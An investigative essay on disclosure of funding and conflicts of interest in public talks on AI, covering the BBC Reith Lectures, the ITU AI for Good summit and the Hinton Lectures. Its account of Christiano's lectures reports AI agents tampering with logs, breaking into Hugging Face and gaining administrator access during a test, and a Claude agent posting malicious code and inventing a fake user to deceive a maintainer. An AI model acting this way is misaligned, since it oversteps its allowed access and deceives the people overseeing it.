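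Russell had two interests in how the public received this argument. His centre works on the kind of remedy he was proposing, and his popular book, *Human Compatible* (2019), laid out his vision of how to develop AI safely, as Prospect magazine noted. A well-received series would probably help both. Listeners could infer the first interest from the centre's name, and anyone who looked him up would find the book.

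Neither CultBox's notice nor UKRI's article mentioned who funded the centre. One of its main funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives large sums for work on catastrophic risks from AI. It announced a grant of about $5.6 million when the centre opened in 2016. The 2019 edition of the guidelines, in force when Russell gave his lectures, contained a similar rule on affiliations and funding, so the producers had to judge whether the grant was relevant.

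There is a decent case for leaving it out. Russell and Hawking published their warning in 2014, two years before the centre opened, so Russell's opinion can't have come from the foundation's funding. The foundation more likely supported him because it already agreed with him. The BBC had also been open about his viewpoint, since it was the reason for the series.

The case for mentioning the funding is stronger, because the draft lists funding separately from viewpoints. If a professor with a large grant from Google had given four lectures arguing that fears about AI were exaggerated, many listeners would have expected the presenter to mention Google. The same applies to a foundation that takes those fears seriously. A presenter can name a centre's largest funder in about five seconds, so lack of airtime is a weak excuse for leaving it out.

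The organisations that hosted the lectures had interests too. Russell gave the first lecture at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the fourth at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle, which helps businesses make more use of data and AI. UKRI used the lectures to promote its investment in British AI research. These hosts had reason to want the public to feel positive about AI, so they are unlikely to have pushed Russell towards his conclusion that the field was on the wrong path. UKRI's article listed the Newcastle centre's funding, £15 million from a public research council and £15 million from Newcastle University, but not who had funded Russell's research.

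### Hannah Fry's work for the BBC and Google DeepMind

CultBox's notice also mentioned a companion series on Radio 4, in which Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry would explore the themes of the lectures. Fry, a mathematician, has presented many BBC science programmes. Since 2019 she has also presented a podcast about AI that DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) commissions, in which she interviews the company's researchers. The podcast carries the company's name, so listeners know who is behind it. Nothing suggests that this work has affected what Fry says on the BBC.

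The BBC's rules on conflicts of interest cover freelance presenters as well as staff. Presenters can work for other organisations, and most freelancers have to, but they should tell the BBC about outside interests that could bear on their programmes. They declare these interests to the BBC and not to the audience, and the BBC then decides whether the outside work is compatible with their presenting.

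For programmes about political controversy or current public policy, Ofcom's Code also requires the broadcaster to make clear to the audience any personal interest of a reporter or presenter that would call the programme's due impartiality into question. The broadcaster must first judge whether an interest would do so.

How the BBC handles Fry's podcast should depend on the programme. The podcast has no bearing on a documentary about the mathematics of queues. It would clearly matter in a programme comparing the safety records of AI companies, where the BBC could mention it on air or ask another presenter to interview Google DeepMind. A general series about living with AI falls in between, and a short mention would be sensible because listeners may not know about the podcast. Fry has presumably also learned a lot about AI from years of talking to the company's researchers, which is a good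 reason for the BBC to want her as a presenter.

### The sentence cut from Rutger Bregman's lecture

Bregman gave the first lecture of his series, *Moral Revolution*, on 28 October 2025 at the BBC Radio Theatre. He criticised elites for their lack of seriousness and their "paralysing cowardice". In a section on US politics, he called Donald Trump "the most openly corrupt president in American history". Bregman said the BBC had commissioned the lecture, reviewed it "through the full editorial process" and recorded it in front of 500 people (BBC News, *Historian criticises BBC for removing Trump line from Radio 4 lecture*). If so, BBC editors had presumably read and accepted the sentence about Trump.

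The BBC was then in a dispute with Trump over its current affairs programme *Panorama*. A 2024 edition had joined two parts of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, the day of the US Capitol riot. The BBC apologised and acknowledged that the edit gave the mistaken impression that Trump had directly called for violence. Its director general, Tim Davie, and the head of BBC News, Deborah Turness, resigned. Trump threatened to sue for up to $5 billion.

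Bregman told Baggs and Goodall in *Censored by the BBC* that, before the lecture was broadcast, somebody had leaked details to the Daily Mail, which attacked the BBC on its front page for inviting him. He said the newspaper also contacted the White House, whose director of communications called him a "horrible anti-Trump individual".

The BBC broadcast the lecture on 25 November without the sentence about corruption. Bregman says that the BBC had warned him it was considering the cut, that he strongly objected, and that it telephoned less than 24 hours before the broadcast to say it was removing the sentence. He also says that the BBC told him US lawyers had advised the cut because of the *Panorama* dispute, and that the sentence would not have been a problem a month earlier.

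A BBC spokesperson said that all BBC programmes had to comply with the editorial guidelines, and that "we made the decision to remove one sentence from the lecture on legal advice". BBC News, citing the same advice, left the sentence out of its own report. Other outlets printed it, including the entertainment news site TheWrap in *Historian Flames BBC for Editing Out His ‘Corrupt’ Trump Comment*.

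The BBC said it had removed only one sentence. In the excerpt Bregman posted online, he called Trump a "convicted reality star" just before the missing sentence and then compared him to the Roman emperor Caligula, so the BBC does not seem to have objected to harsh criticism of Trump in general.

Bregman said he was "genuinely dismayed" and that people were free to disagree with his words but should worry about "self-censorship driven by fear". He also thought that the BBC's two explanations, editorial standards and legal advice, were inconsistent. According to TheWrap, he insisted that the sentence "wasn't inaccurate" and that the BBC had removed it because of legal fears. He rejected the BBC's statement that the lawyers had made the decision, telling Baggs and Goodall that "lawyers don't make decisions, leaders do".

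The two sides disagree mainly about whether the legal risk justified cutting the sentence. The BBC said that it acted on legal advice, and it did not say that the sentence was false. "Most openly corrupt" is a judgement that an editor can't verify in the way that one verifies a date. That was as true in October as in November, but the legal risk changed in between.

A broadcaster can be liable for what a guest says on air, and the BBC would have to pay any damages out of money meant for programmes. With a claim for billions of dollars possible, cutting one sentence may have looked like a sensible precaution. Some observers criticised the decision. In the International Bar Association's *President Trump targeting the BBC is a major challenge to media freedom*, the former Guardian editor Alan Rusbridger said that removing a single line out of fear of making Trump "even crosser" showed the chilling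 effect of such legal action. *How the BBC censored the line* (2025), a post on the law blog The Empty City, questioned whether the legal reasons made sense. It is hard to judge between the BBC and its critics without seeing the legal advice.

The Empty City also pointed out that the BBC's published transcript leaves out the sentence. Comparing the transcript with the broadcast would therefore not have revealed the cut. The public learned about it because Bregman wrote about it on social media after the broadcast. Lecturers with fewer followers, or those hoping for another invitation, might have kept quiet.

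The BBC itself had a conflict of interest in this case, because it was deciding what its listeners should hear while facing a possible lawsuit from the person the sentence criticised. That is a reason to tell listeners about the edit, though it doesn't make the decision wrong. An announcer could have told them without repeating the sentence.

### Legal review and the lecture on AI

Bregman gave the fourth lecture, on AI and the power of technology companies, on 11 November at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business in Silicon Valley, before the first lecture had been broadcast. *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, a summary by the event's co-host, Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, quotes him as saying that a revolutionary technology was "threatening our very existence" and that companies were "summoning a godlike intelligence". He compared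 anger at the industry with the temperance movement, the nineteenth-century campaign against alcohol, and predicted that there might soon be mass resistance to the AI arms race. He also said that people wanted more regulation by a margin of three to one.

A script like this could pass a strict legal review with all of its weakest claims unchanged, because a lawyer looks mainly for statements that could lead somebody to sue. A specialist checking for accuracy would pick out different ones. Bregman said, for example, that there was little evidence of warfare before agriculture. Archaeologists dispute this, but it libels no one. AI researchers disagree about whether AI threatens human existence, and that claim also carries almost no legal risk. The three-to-one figure depends on which survey he meant and how the question was worded.

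Legal review may also affect talks on AI risk unevenly. AI companies and their executives can afford lawyers, so a broadcaster will probably be most careful with specific accusations against them, such as a claim that a named company hid a safety failure. It has much less reason to worry about a speaker who says AI will certainly destroy humanity, or certainly won't. Yet the specific accusation may be the best-supported statement in the talk and the most useful to the public.

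A libel lawyer also has little reason to ask about the speaker's ties. Bregman's latest book, *Moral Ambition*, urges readers to devote themselves to doing good, and his third lecture offered a plan for moral change, so he too had a modest interest in how the series was received. The BBC had four weeks between recording and broadcasting his first lecture, which is long enough to send a script to an outside specialist and ask a lecturer for a list of relevant ties. Both would cost far less than a lawsuit.

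## Slides removed from a keynote at the UN's AI for Good summit

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies bias in AI systems and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva on 8 July 2025. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs the summit. Birhane says that about two hours before the keynote, ITU staff asked her to remove references to the war in Gaza and accusations against technology companies, some of which were supporting the event. The organisers had received her slides a week before the keynote and, by her account, had raised no earlier objection. She removed most of this material before speaking.

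### The morning of the talk

Three weeks earlier, ITU's *Featured speakers and demos at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) had listed Birhane alongside speakers from Amazon, Meta, Salesforce, Sony and Alibaba. Her talk was titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can fix social problems. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, wrote that she had sent an abstract more than a month before the summit. In *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), an interview with Sara Goudarzi for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she said she had declined the summit's yearly invitations to a "fireside chat", an informal interview on stage, and accepted in 2025 only because the invitation was for a keynote.

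Early on the day of the talk, the organisers emailed her to ask her to come in and rehearse. She arrived just after 8:00 for a talk at about 10:30. They praised her work at length, then told her that she had to either change her slides or do a fireside chat without visuals.

They went through the slides one by one. According to Birhane, the organisers wanted her to delete every mention of Palestine and Israel, change "genocide" to "war crimes", and drop a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data through file-sharing torrents. She made these changes and also removed the mentions of Gaza, but she refused to remove a slide with the slogan "No AI for War Crimes" and the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers said she could keep it if she added hundreds of other logos, so that it did not single out those five companies.

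The organisers then told Birhane to withdraw, but reversed that decision about ten minutes later, and the slide stayed. Birhane thinks they relented because another speaker, who happened to be in the room, had suggested that she talk to The New York Times. The organisers have not confirmed this.

The talk was still highly critical. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), Birhane accuses Microsoft and Google of promoting AI for good while working with governments that enable war crimes. She asks the UN to end its partnerships with the companies, and says that being allowed to speak about this on the main stage is "a good start".

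The official video leaves out the first five or six minutes, and Birhane says the organisers did not explain why. The transcript also begins partway through the talk. Its 868 seconds of speech and the missing minutes add up to roughly the 20 minutes scheduled in the programme. A technical fault seems the most likely explanation, because the criticism of Microsoft and Google comes near the end, and someone editing the video to protect them would have cut that part.

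### One witness and a brief reply

Almost everything known about the negotiation comes from Birhane. Among the outlets that covered it, the Geneva Solutions newsletter (Jefford, 2025, *Daily Brief*) relied on an interview with her, and Coda Story condensed her blog post. She has published the original and altered slides, so anyone can check what changed, but not who asked for the changes. The speaker who mentioned The New York Times could confirm part of her account, but she does not name that person.

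The ITU told Coda Story that all speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. It did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane's account is probably right in outline, because the ITU would have had good reason to deny the demands if she had invented them. The ITU also gave Coda no reason for the changes, whereas the BBC cited legal advice when it cut a sentence from a Reith Lecture four months later. Birhane told Coda that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her afterwards or apologised. In its closing statement, the ITU (2025) reported more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries and did not mention the dispute.

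### Sponsors, speakers and member states

In February 2025, ITU's *AI agents for good?* (2025) listed Microsoft, one of the companies on the disputed slide, as the summit's only Diamond sponsor, the highest level. The two Gold sponsors were South Korean and Japanese government ministries, and the Swiss government co-convened the event. Cisco, whose logo was also on the slide, and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights were lower-level partners. Other companies may have signed up between February and July.

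The ITU is more open than the Royal Society or the Royal Institution about what sponsors receive. Its *2025 AI for Good Global Summit Sponsorships Exhibition brochure* priced Diamond sponsorship at 250,000 Swiss francs and Gold at 150,000. A Diamond sponsor got a showcase on the main stage, a presentation on a smaller stage, a welcome address at the speakers' reception, two seats at a lunch on AI governance and one seat at a lunch with UN leaders. The brochure doesn't show whether Microsoft paid the full price.

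Birhane counted 82 speakers on the main stage, including 37 from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. According to the brochure, the 2024 summit's audience was 18% industry, 10% start-ups and small businesses, and 14% academia. Companies therefore seem to have made up a much larger share of the main-stage speakers than of the audience, and academics a smaller share.

Yet the summit's speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have all warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of large technology companies. Birhane differed from them in that she brought slides in which she accused particular companies of complicity in a particular war.

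Governments also have a stake in what speakers say at an ITU event. The agency has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Israel and the United States are both member states, and all five companies on the slide have their headquarters in the United States.

### Did sponsorship influence the changes?

No document or witness shows that a sponsor asked for changes or that anyone at the ITU mentioned sponsorship during the negotiation. Birhane inferred from the cuts and the list of speakers that the organisers were protecting "big tech and Summit sponsors".

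The requests have several possible explanations. Concern for sponsors would explain the objection to the logos, but not the removal of the words "Gaza" and "Palestine". That looks more like caution about a member state. Meta was not on the February list of sponsors, although its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was due to speak. A lawyer worried about defamation might have objected to the Meta slide and the logos regardless of who the sponsors were.

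The organisers may also have seen the logo slide as part of a campaign against their event. A week earlier, AI scholars and human rights advocates had circulated an open letter, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, which urged the UN to stop legitimising the industry. Birhane's slogan was similar. In her blog post she expressed solidarity with the Palestinian committee that leads the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS) movement, which campaigns against some of the same companies. An audience would reasonably want to know about that sympathy, just as it would want to know if a speaker worked at Microsoft. Her sympathy does not make her evidence wrong, and she mentions no payment or formal role.

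The outcome counts somewhat against the theory that the ITU put its sponsors first. It eventually let a speaker display its Diamond sponsor's logo under a slogan about war crimes and ask the UN to break with the company, though only after telling her to withdraw.

Proof that no sponsor had complained would not settle the question either. Staff who hope to sell another 250,000-franc package next year could feel uneasy about such a slide without hearing from Microsoft. Emails between the organisers might show what worried them, but journalists would struggle to get those because the freedom of information laws that gave access to the Science Museum's contracts generally do not apply to UN agencies.

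### The host's right to set terms

The case for letting hosts review talks depends on the hosts looking for errors, or at least serving the audience. But a host with sponsors and member governments also has its relationships with them to protect. If its staff ask for changes at the last minute, without written criteria, even the speaker can't tell whether they are honestly concerned about defamation or want to please a sponsor.

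In the ITU's defense, a host may set terms for its own event. Nobody has a right to give a keynote, and the ITU could have chosen not to invite Birhane. The agency also depends on the cooperation of 194 governments, so it has an understandable reason not to let a guest accuse one of them of genocide. Speakers who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. According to the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Birhane later gave the full talk at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival. Mozilla had its own tie to her, since the ITU's speaker list had described her as a Mozilla fellow.

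This reply shows that the ITU had the authority to refuse the slides, but it does not justify how the ITU used that authority. Speakers can read terms before accepting them, but Birhane was already in the building with her talk ready when she heard the objections, which left her in a poor bargaining position. Going elsewhere also meant losing the audience she had come for, who she told Goudarzi needed to hear her message. The ITU also said publicly that speakers could share their views, so it was not openly claiming a right to restrict them.

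It is also hard to find a neutral rule that fits the organisers' requests. A ban on company logos would have covered the sponsors' logos, which the brochure promised to display "throughout the venue". A rule against accusing states of crimes before a court had ruled would have excluded both "genocide" and "war crimes", because no international court had reached a verdict on either charge over Gaza, yet the organisers accepted "war crimes". They may have had a sensible reason, but they never published one.

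The review also does not seem to have been about accuracy, since none of the requests Birhane describes concerned whether a claim was true. In the talk she said, citing the International Energy Agency, that data centres would use about 4.5% of the world's energy, and called this a conservative, best-case estimate. The agency's main projection in its 2025 report on energy and AI was just under 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use. A specialist could have queried her figure during the week the ITU had the slides.

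### What a defensible review would have looked like

The ITU could have published its criteria when it invited speakers. These might have allowed criticism of a named company if the speaker cited a public source, which Birhane says she could do for everything she presented. They might also have barred accusations against member states. Many people would object to the second rule, but Birhane could have read it and declined the invitation, and others could have criticised the ITU for it.

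The summit already had a written rule requiring prior approval of content for one type of event. Sponsors could pay 20,000 francs to run a workshop elsewhere in Geneva on the day before the summit, and the brochure made the content "subject to ITU's prior approval". The brochure gave no criteria for approval, but sponsors at least knew about the review before they paid. Keynote speakers may have received terms with their invitations, though neither Birhane nor the ITU has mentioned any.

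The organisers had the abstract for more than a month, so they could easily have raised their concerns earlier. Birhane would then have had time to find better sources, reword a slide or withdraw quietly. Written reasons for each slide would have let outsiders judge the decision afterwards. They would also have given staff some protection against pressure, since few officials would want to tell a speaker in writing that their reason was a company's sponsorship.

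An appeal needs to be heard by someone who does not raise money for the summit. More than 50 UN bodies were partners in the 2025 event, and a person from one of them could have heard the case in an afternoon. That person would not have been fully independent, but would have had less to lose than the people selling sponsorship packages. For the wording about Gaza, the organisers could have asked a specialist in humanitarian law, as one of their partners was an academy for that subject.

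### The 2026 summit

The ITU has not announced any rules on reviewing talks since the dispute. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), a presentation to its governing council that May, covered speakers, sponsors and ticket prices but not the vetting of talks. Its June announcement of the programme did not mention vetting either (ITU, 2026). The ITU may have changed its internal procedures, but a speaker deciding whether to accept an invitation would have no way of knowing.

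Its ties to industry grew. The number of Diamond sponsors rose from the one listed in February 2025 to six, including Microsoft and three Chinese telecoms companies. Four of the five companies on Birhane's slide now supported the summit in some way:

| Company on the slide | Role listed in February 2025 | Role listed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Diamond sponsor | Diamond sponsor and session partner |
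| Amazon | None | Gold sponsor and networking partner, through Amazon Web Services |
| Google | None | Networking partner |
| Cisco | Networking and session partner | Session partner |
| Palantir | None | None |

The ITU also set up an AI for Good Global Commission of politicians, executives and UN officials. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would co-chair it with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission* (Carey, 2026) lists Amazon's chief executive, Microsoft's president and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic among its members. After the summit, the ITU (2026) described the commission's first meeting as at the heart of it.

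At least one sponsor's involvement was clearly labelled. The page for GZERO Media's *Can AI help solve global crises?* (2026), a panel recorded at the summit, lists Microsoft as a partner in presenting it and the company's president as one of the speakers.

The advertised speakers again included people who warn about AI, such as Bengio, Russell and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. Birhane, who had told Goudarzi that she did not expect another invitation, was not listed. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *Protest disrupts Amazon CTO's AI summit presentation on Israel cloud contract* that security staff removed pro-Palestinian activists who interrupted a summit talk by Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels. The activists demanded that Amazon drop Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract worth about $1.2 billion that it and Google hold with Israel.

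## The Hinton Lectures and a speaker from OpenAI's board

The Hinton Lectures are a yearly series of public talks on AI risk in Toronto, named after Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The organisers have not announced an AI company as a sponsor, so they have less reason to worry about offending one than the organisers of the AI for Good summit do. At the Hinton Lectures, it is mostly individuals who have ties to AI companies. The lecturer in November 2026 was Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, two months earlier. He told his audience there was a high risk that AI systems would take control of the world within three years.

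### Founders, sponsors and a paid article

Hinton founded the series in 2024 with the Global Risk Institute (GRI), a non-profit that works on risk management for the financial industry. When the Global Risk Institute (2024) announced the first lectures, its 48 members included government bodies, banks, insurers and pension managers. The AI Safety Foundation (AISF), a Canadian charity, was a partner from the start and now produces the series. The AISF's press release *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025) lists the GRI as founding sponsor and the insurer Manulife as presenting sponsor, but doesn't give the value of either sponsorship.

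Banks and insurers buy AI systems and could lose a lot of money if those systems failed, so the sponsors have some interest in the subject, though a much weaker one than an AI company would have. The AISF has a more direct interest because its stated purpose is to increase awareness and understanding of the catastrophic risks of AI, so it can't be expected to run a neutral debate on whether those risks exist.

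The AISF was less open about its advertising in 2025. The charity paid for an article on the technology news site BetaKit, *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*. The article has a news headline, a short account of research by that year's lecturer, Owain Evans, and several quotations from him, including a warning not to assume that "very smart CEOs" have the answers on safety. The words "Presented by" and the charity's name come after the last paragraph. The article mentions earlier that the AISF organises the event, but a reader could finish the article without realising that the AISF had also paid for it.

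### The people who choose the speakers

A committee of five chooses the lecturer. In 2024 the GRI named the members as Beth Barnes, Roger Grosse, Geoffrey Hinton, Shane Legg and Jade Leung. It called them renowned experts in AI but did not give their employers. Legg co-founded DeepMind and was still a senior scientist at Google DeepMind. Barnes and Leung had worked at OpenAI. Barnes had since founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Leung had moved to the British government's AI Safety Institute. Hinton had left Google in 2023.

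Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had published research with Anthropic in 2023. According to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), by January 2026 he was dividing his time between the university and Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. All five members of the committee had therefore worked for or with a leading AI company, and at least one still did.

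Rickwood (2024), in *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight*, gave a slightly different list, with Hinton, Grosse and another Toronto academic, David Duvenaud, on both the AISF's board and the nominating committee. Duvenaud is not on the GRI's list, so he may have joined later, or Rickwood may have confused the two bodies. Duvenaud too had a recent tie to an AI company. He led a team at Anthropic during a sabbatical in 2023–2024, according to *David Duvenaud*, a biography on the website of MATS, a research training programme. He has also advised Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to LawZero's *David Duvenaud*.

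In 2025 the AISF again referred to a committee of five "globally recognized AI safety experts", but it named only Hinton. This was less transparent than the 2024 list, because outsiders can't look up the members' employers without their names.

Despite these ties, the lectures do not seem to flatter the industry. The first lecturer, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, spoke about AI systems that escape human control, addictive AI companions, and the likelihood that a few companies would dominate the market. According to the Global Risk Institute's *AI RISING*, he proposed open-source models and public oversight as a counterweight. Evans lectured on deception and sabotage by AI systems.

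The committee is more likely to affect which opinions about the danger the audience hears. A panel of safety experts working for a charity that exists to publicise catastrophic risks will probably not choose a speaker who thinks those risks are remote. One such person is the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who expects AI to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near future, according to *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, by the Romanian outlet Antena 3. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to companies selecting scientists whose views already suit them, and the same objection could be made to the lecture series. The organisers could answer it by inviting a sceptic to respond to each lecture.

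The organisers' announcements give no indication that anyone reviews the lectures beforehand. The main check on content comes afterwards, when people can examine the slides and recordings. The GRI posted Steinhardt's slides, Evans posted his own in *Hinton Lectures 2025*, and recordings of all three series are online.

### Christiano's three lectures

Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language models into chatbots. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he still runs.

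In the first lecture, on 9 November, he explained why AI systems might try to take control. Developers train them to get high scores, and some systems learn that cheating is easier than doing the task. He described OpenAI agents that, during a cybersecurity test, tampered with logs, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test. He argued that this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, although the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. His other main example involved Anthropic's Claude. Field (2026) describes in *‘Sock puppets’* how a Claude agent in a British government test posted malicious code, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable.

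The second lecture was about why such an attempt might succeed. Companies want AI to do the research that produces better AI, and each improvement could then speed up the next. Christiano cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI systems had done less than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now managed about 40%. Over two months, he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds, but he described the data as weak. He also discussed the advantages AI might have over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons.

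In the third lecture he discussed remedies, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He thought developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they need to.

Christiano has put several numbers on these fears, which do not necessarily conflict because they refer to different events. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae, citing Gizmodo. In the first lecture he said that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which he does not expect them to do. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), a Bulgarian report, quotes him as giving a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether through death,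 enslavement or collateral damage.

He also acknowledged to the audience that there is no model or set of comparable cases for calculating such a risk, and that any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Listeners therefore have to take such a forecast on trust, which is why his ties matter.

### How the organisers and others described his ties

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company. In its announcement, the Foundation said it holds "a significant equity stake" in that company, so the charity Christiano helps to govern becomes richer when OpenAI's value rises. The announcement does not mention whether he is paid for the work or still has shares from his time as an employee. Dir.bg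 implied that he has a stake in OpenAI, but gave no evidence.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models. According to a footnote, he will recuse himself there from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Recusing himself only from tests of OpenAI's own models would have left him with a conflict, because a finding that a rival's model was dangerous could help OpenAI.

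The lecture organisers also disclosed the board seat. Infobae took the date Christiano joined, 9 September, from the series' website. When he spoke to journalists in October, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* listed his positions at OpenAI, ARC and CAISI, and noted that he did not discuss particular companies' decisions.

News outlets varied more:

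- BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) put the tie in its headline and listed the other roles in the text. The paid article of the year before had evidently not made the site shy about disclosure.
- Field, writing for Forbes Australia, captioned two quotations "Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI". That is true of his old job, but it would lead most readers to think that he had left for good.
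- Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* made the opposite mistake in September. He oversees the company from the charity's board, and the company did not hire him.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, gave the fullest account. It republished the lectures (Christiano and Wiblin) with an introduction by its host, Rob Wiblin. He listed the OpenAI, CAISI and ARC roles and said that Christiano "doesn't work at OpenAI" and was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI or its board. Wiblin was also open about his own views. He called the lectures incredibly important and begged listeners to do something about AI risk, preferably by taking a full-time job in the field, which is the kind of career that 80,000 Hours promotes.

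### The Good Ventures gift

Hinton, who hosted and introduced the lectures, also has funding ties. In January 2026 the University of Toronto announced a US$700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support his work as a "global ambassador for AI safety". The money goes through the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Duvenaud co-directs, and is meant to let Hinton choose the events and conversations that will help AI safety most. The university did not connect the gift with the Hinton Lectures.

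Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. His philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, declined to comment to the newspaper. The Logic's *Doom Inc* reported that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given US$30 million to OpenAI.

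The university's article mentions that Grosse, a professor it quotes praising Hinton, works for Anthropic. It does not mention Moskovitz, the donor, or his investment in the company, which could be worth far more than Grosse's tie to it.

It is unclear what such a donor would want Hinton to say. Opponents of the AI safety movement, including political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI, accuse it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. If they are right, an investor might welcome alarming lectures, but would probably lose money if governments stopped the development of advanced AI, as some of the people Hinton has alarmed want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

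Like Stuart Russell, Hinton stated his opinions before the money arrived, and he had been issuing these warnings since 2023. The gift can still help him be heard more often than equally distinguished scientists who are less worried.

### The interests in one place

The table below applies the same questions to everyone involved in the 2026 lectures and to the previous year's sponsors. The last column shows only the direction in which an interest could influence them.

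| Who | Interest | Where disclosed | Which way it might push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Seats on the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee | Series website, OpenAI Foundation, BetaKit, Christiano and Wiblin | Towards trust in OpenAI's oversight, or towards urgency, which makes the committee more important |
| Christiano | Pay for the board seat, or OpenAI shares, if he has either | Not covered in the Foundation's announcement or Wiblin's introduction | Against measures that would reduce OpenAI's value |
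| Christiano | Runs ARC, a non-profit working on AI safety | BetaKit, Christiano and Wiblin | Towards alarm, which may attract donors |
| Christiano | Advises CAISI | OpenAI Foundation, BetaKit | Towards a larger role for government testing |
| Hinton | Good Ventures gift for his public work | University of Toronto | Towards alarm about advanced AI |
| Hinton | The donor's early investment in Anthropic | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Towards rules that suit Anthropic, and against a complete halt |
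| Hinton | Former vice president of Google; author of the book *Smarter Than Us* | Penguin's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a publisher's biography | The book towards alarm; the old job either way |
| AISF | Exists to raise awareness of catastrophic risks | Its own press release | Towards alarm |
| AISF directors | Duvenaud's former job at Anthropic; Grosse's current one (he was a director in 2024) | LawZero, University of Toronto | Towards gentler treatment of Anthropic |
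| GRI and Manulife (2025) | Financial firms that use AI and could lose from its failures | Named as sponsors in the press release | Towards cautious adoption |

The entries suggest biases in different directions, so nobody could add them up to get a net bias. The table is more useful for showing how much work it would take to find these ties. Most were public, but someone who attended the lectures would have had to read a charity's announcement, a university's news page, a publisher's website and an American newspaper. The organisers could have listed them on one page. They would have needed to ask Christiano only about the second row, which would also come first on a medical journal's disclosure form.

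### Inside knowledge and speaking personally

The Polish technology site Spider's Web argued in *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) that Christiano's position was a reason to listen to him. It granted that people naturally roll their eyes at another grand prophecy from the AI industry, but made an exception for a man who had helped to develop RLHF and now sat on OpenAI's safety committee. This argument has considerable merit. Christiano could explain from experience why a method he helped to invent will, in his words, "probably break down at some point", and hardly anyone without ties to the industry could have done that as well.

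Several of his statements also went against his own interests. He used a serious failure at OpenAI as a leading example. The day after he joined the board, he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He also told BetaKit that ARC's chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%, an estimate unlikely to help raise money for it.

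But inside knowledge is useful to an audience only if the speaker can share it. Christiano complained in the second lecture that companies hold the most important information. He said that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and had reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. The audience had to take this on trust, and METR itself began as a project within ARC. Christiano may be in a similar position at OpenAI, where his committee presumably sees confidential reports. Between September and November he became more worried about acceleration, and the main public reason he gave was AI's sudden progress in mathematics in October. If he had also seen evidence inside the company, whether worrying or reassuring, he might not have been free to share it.

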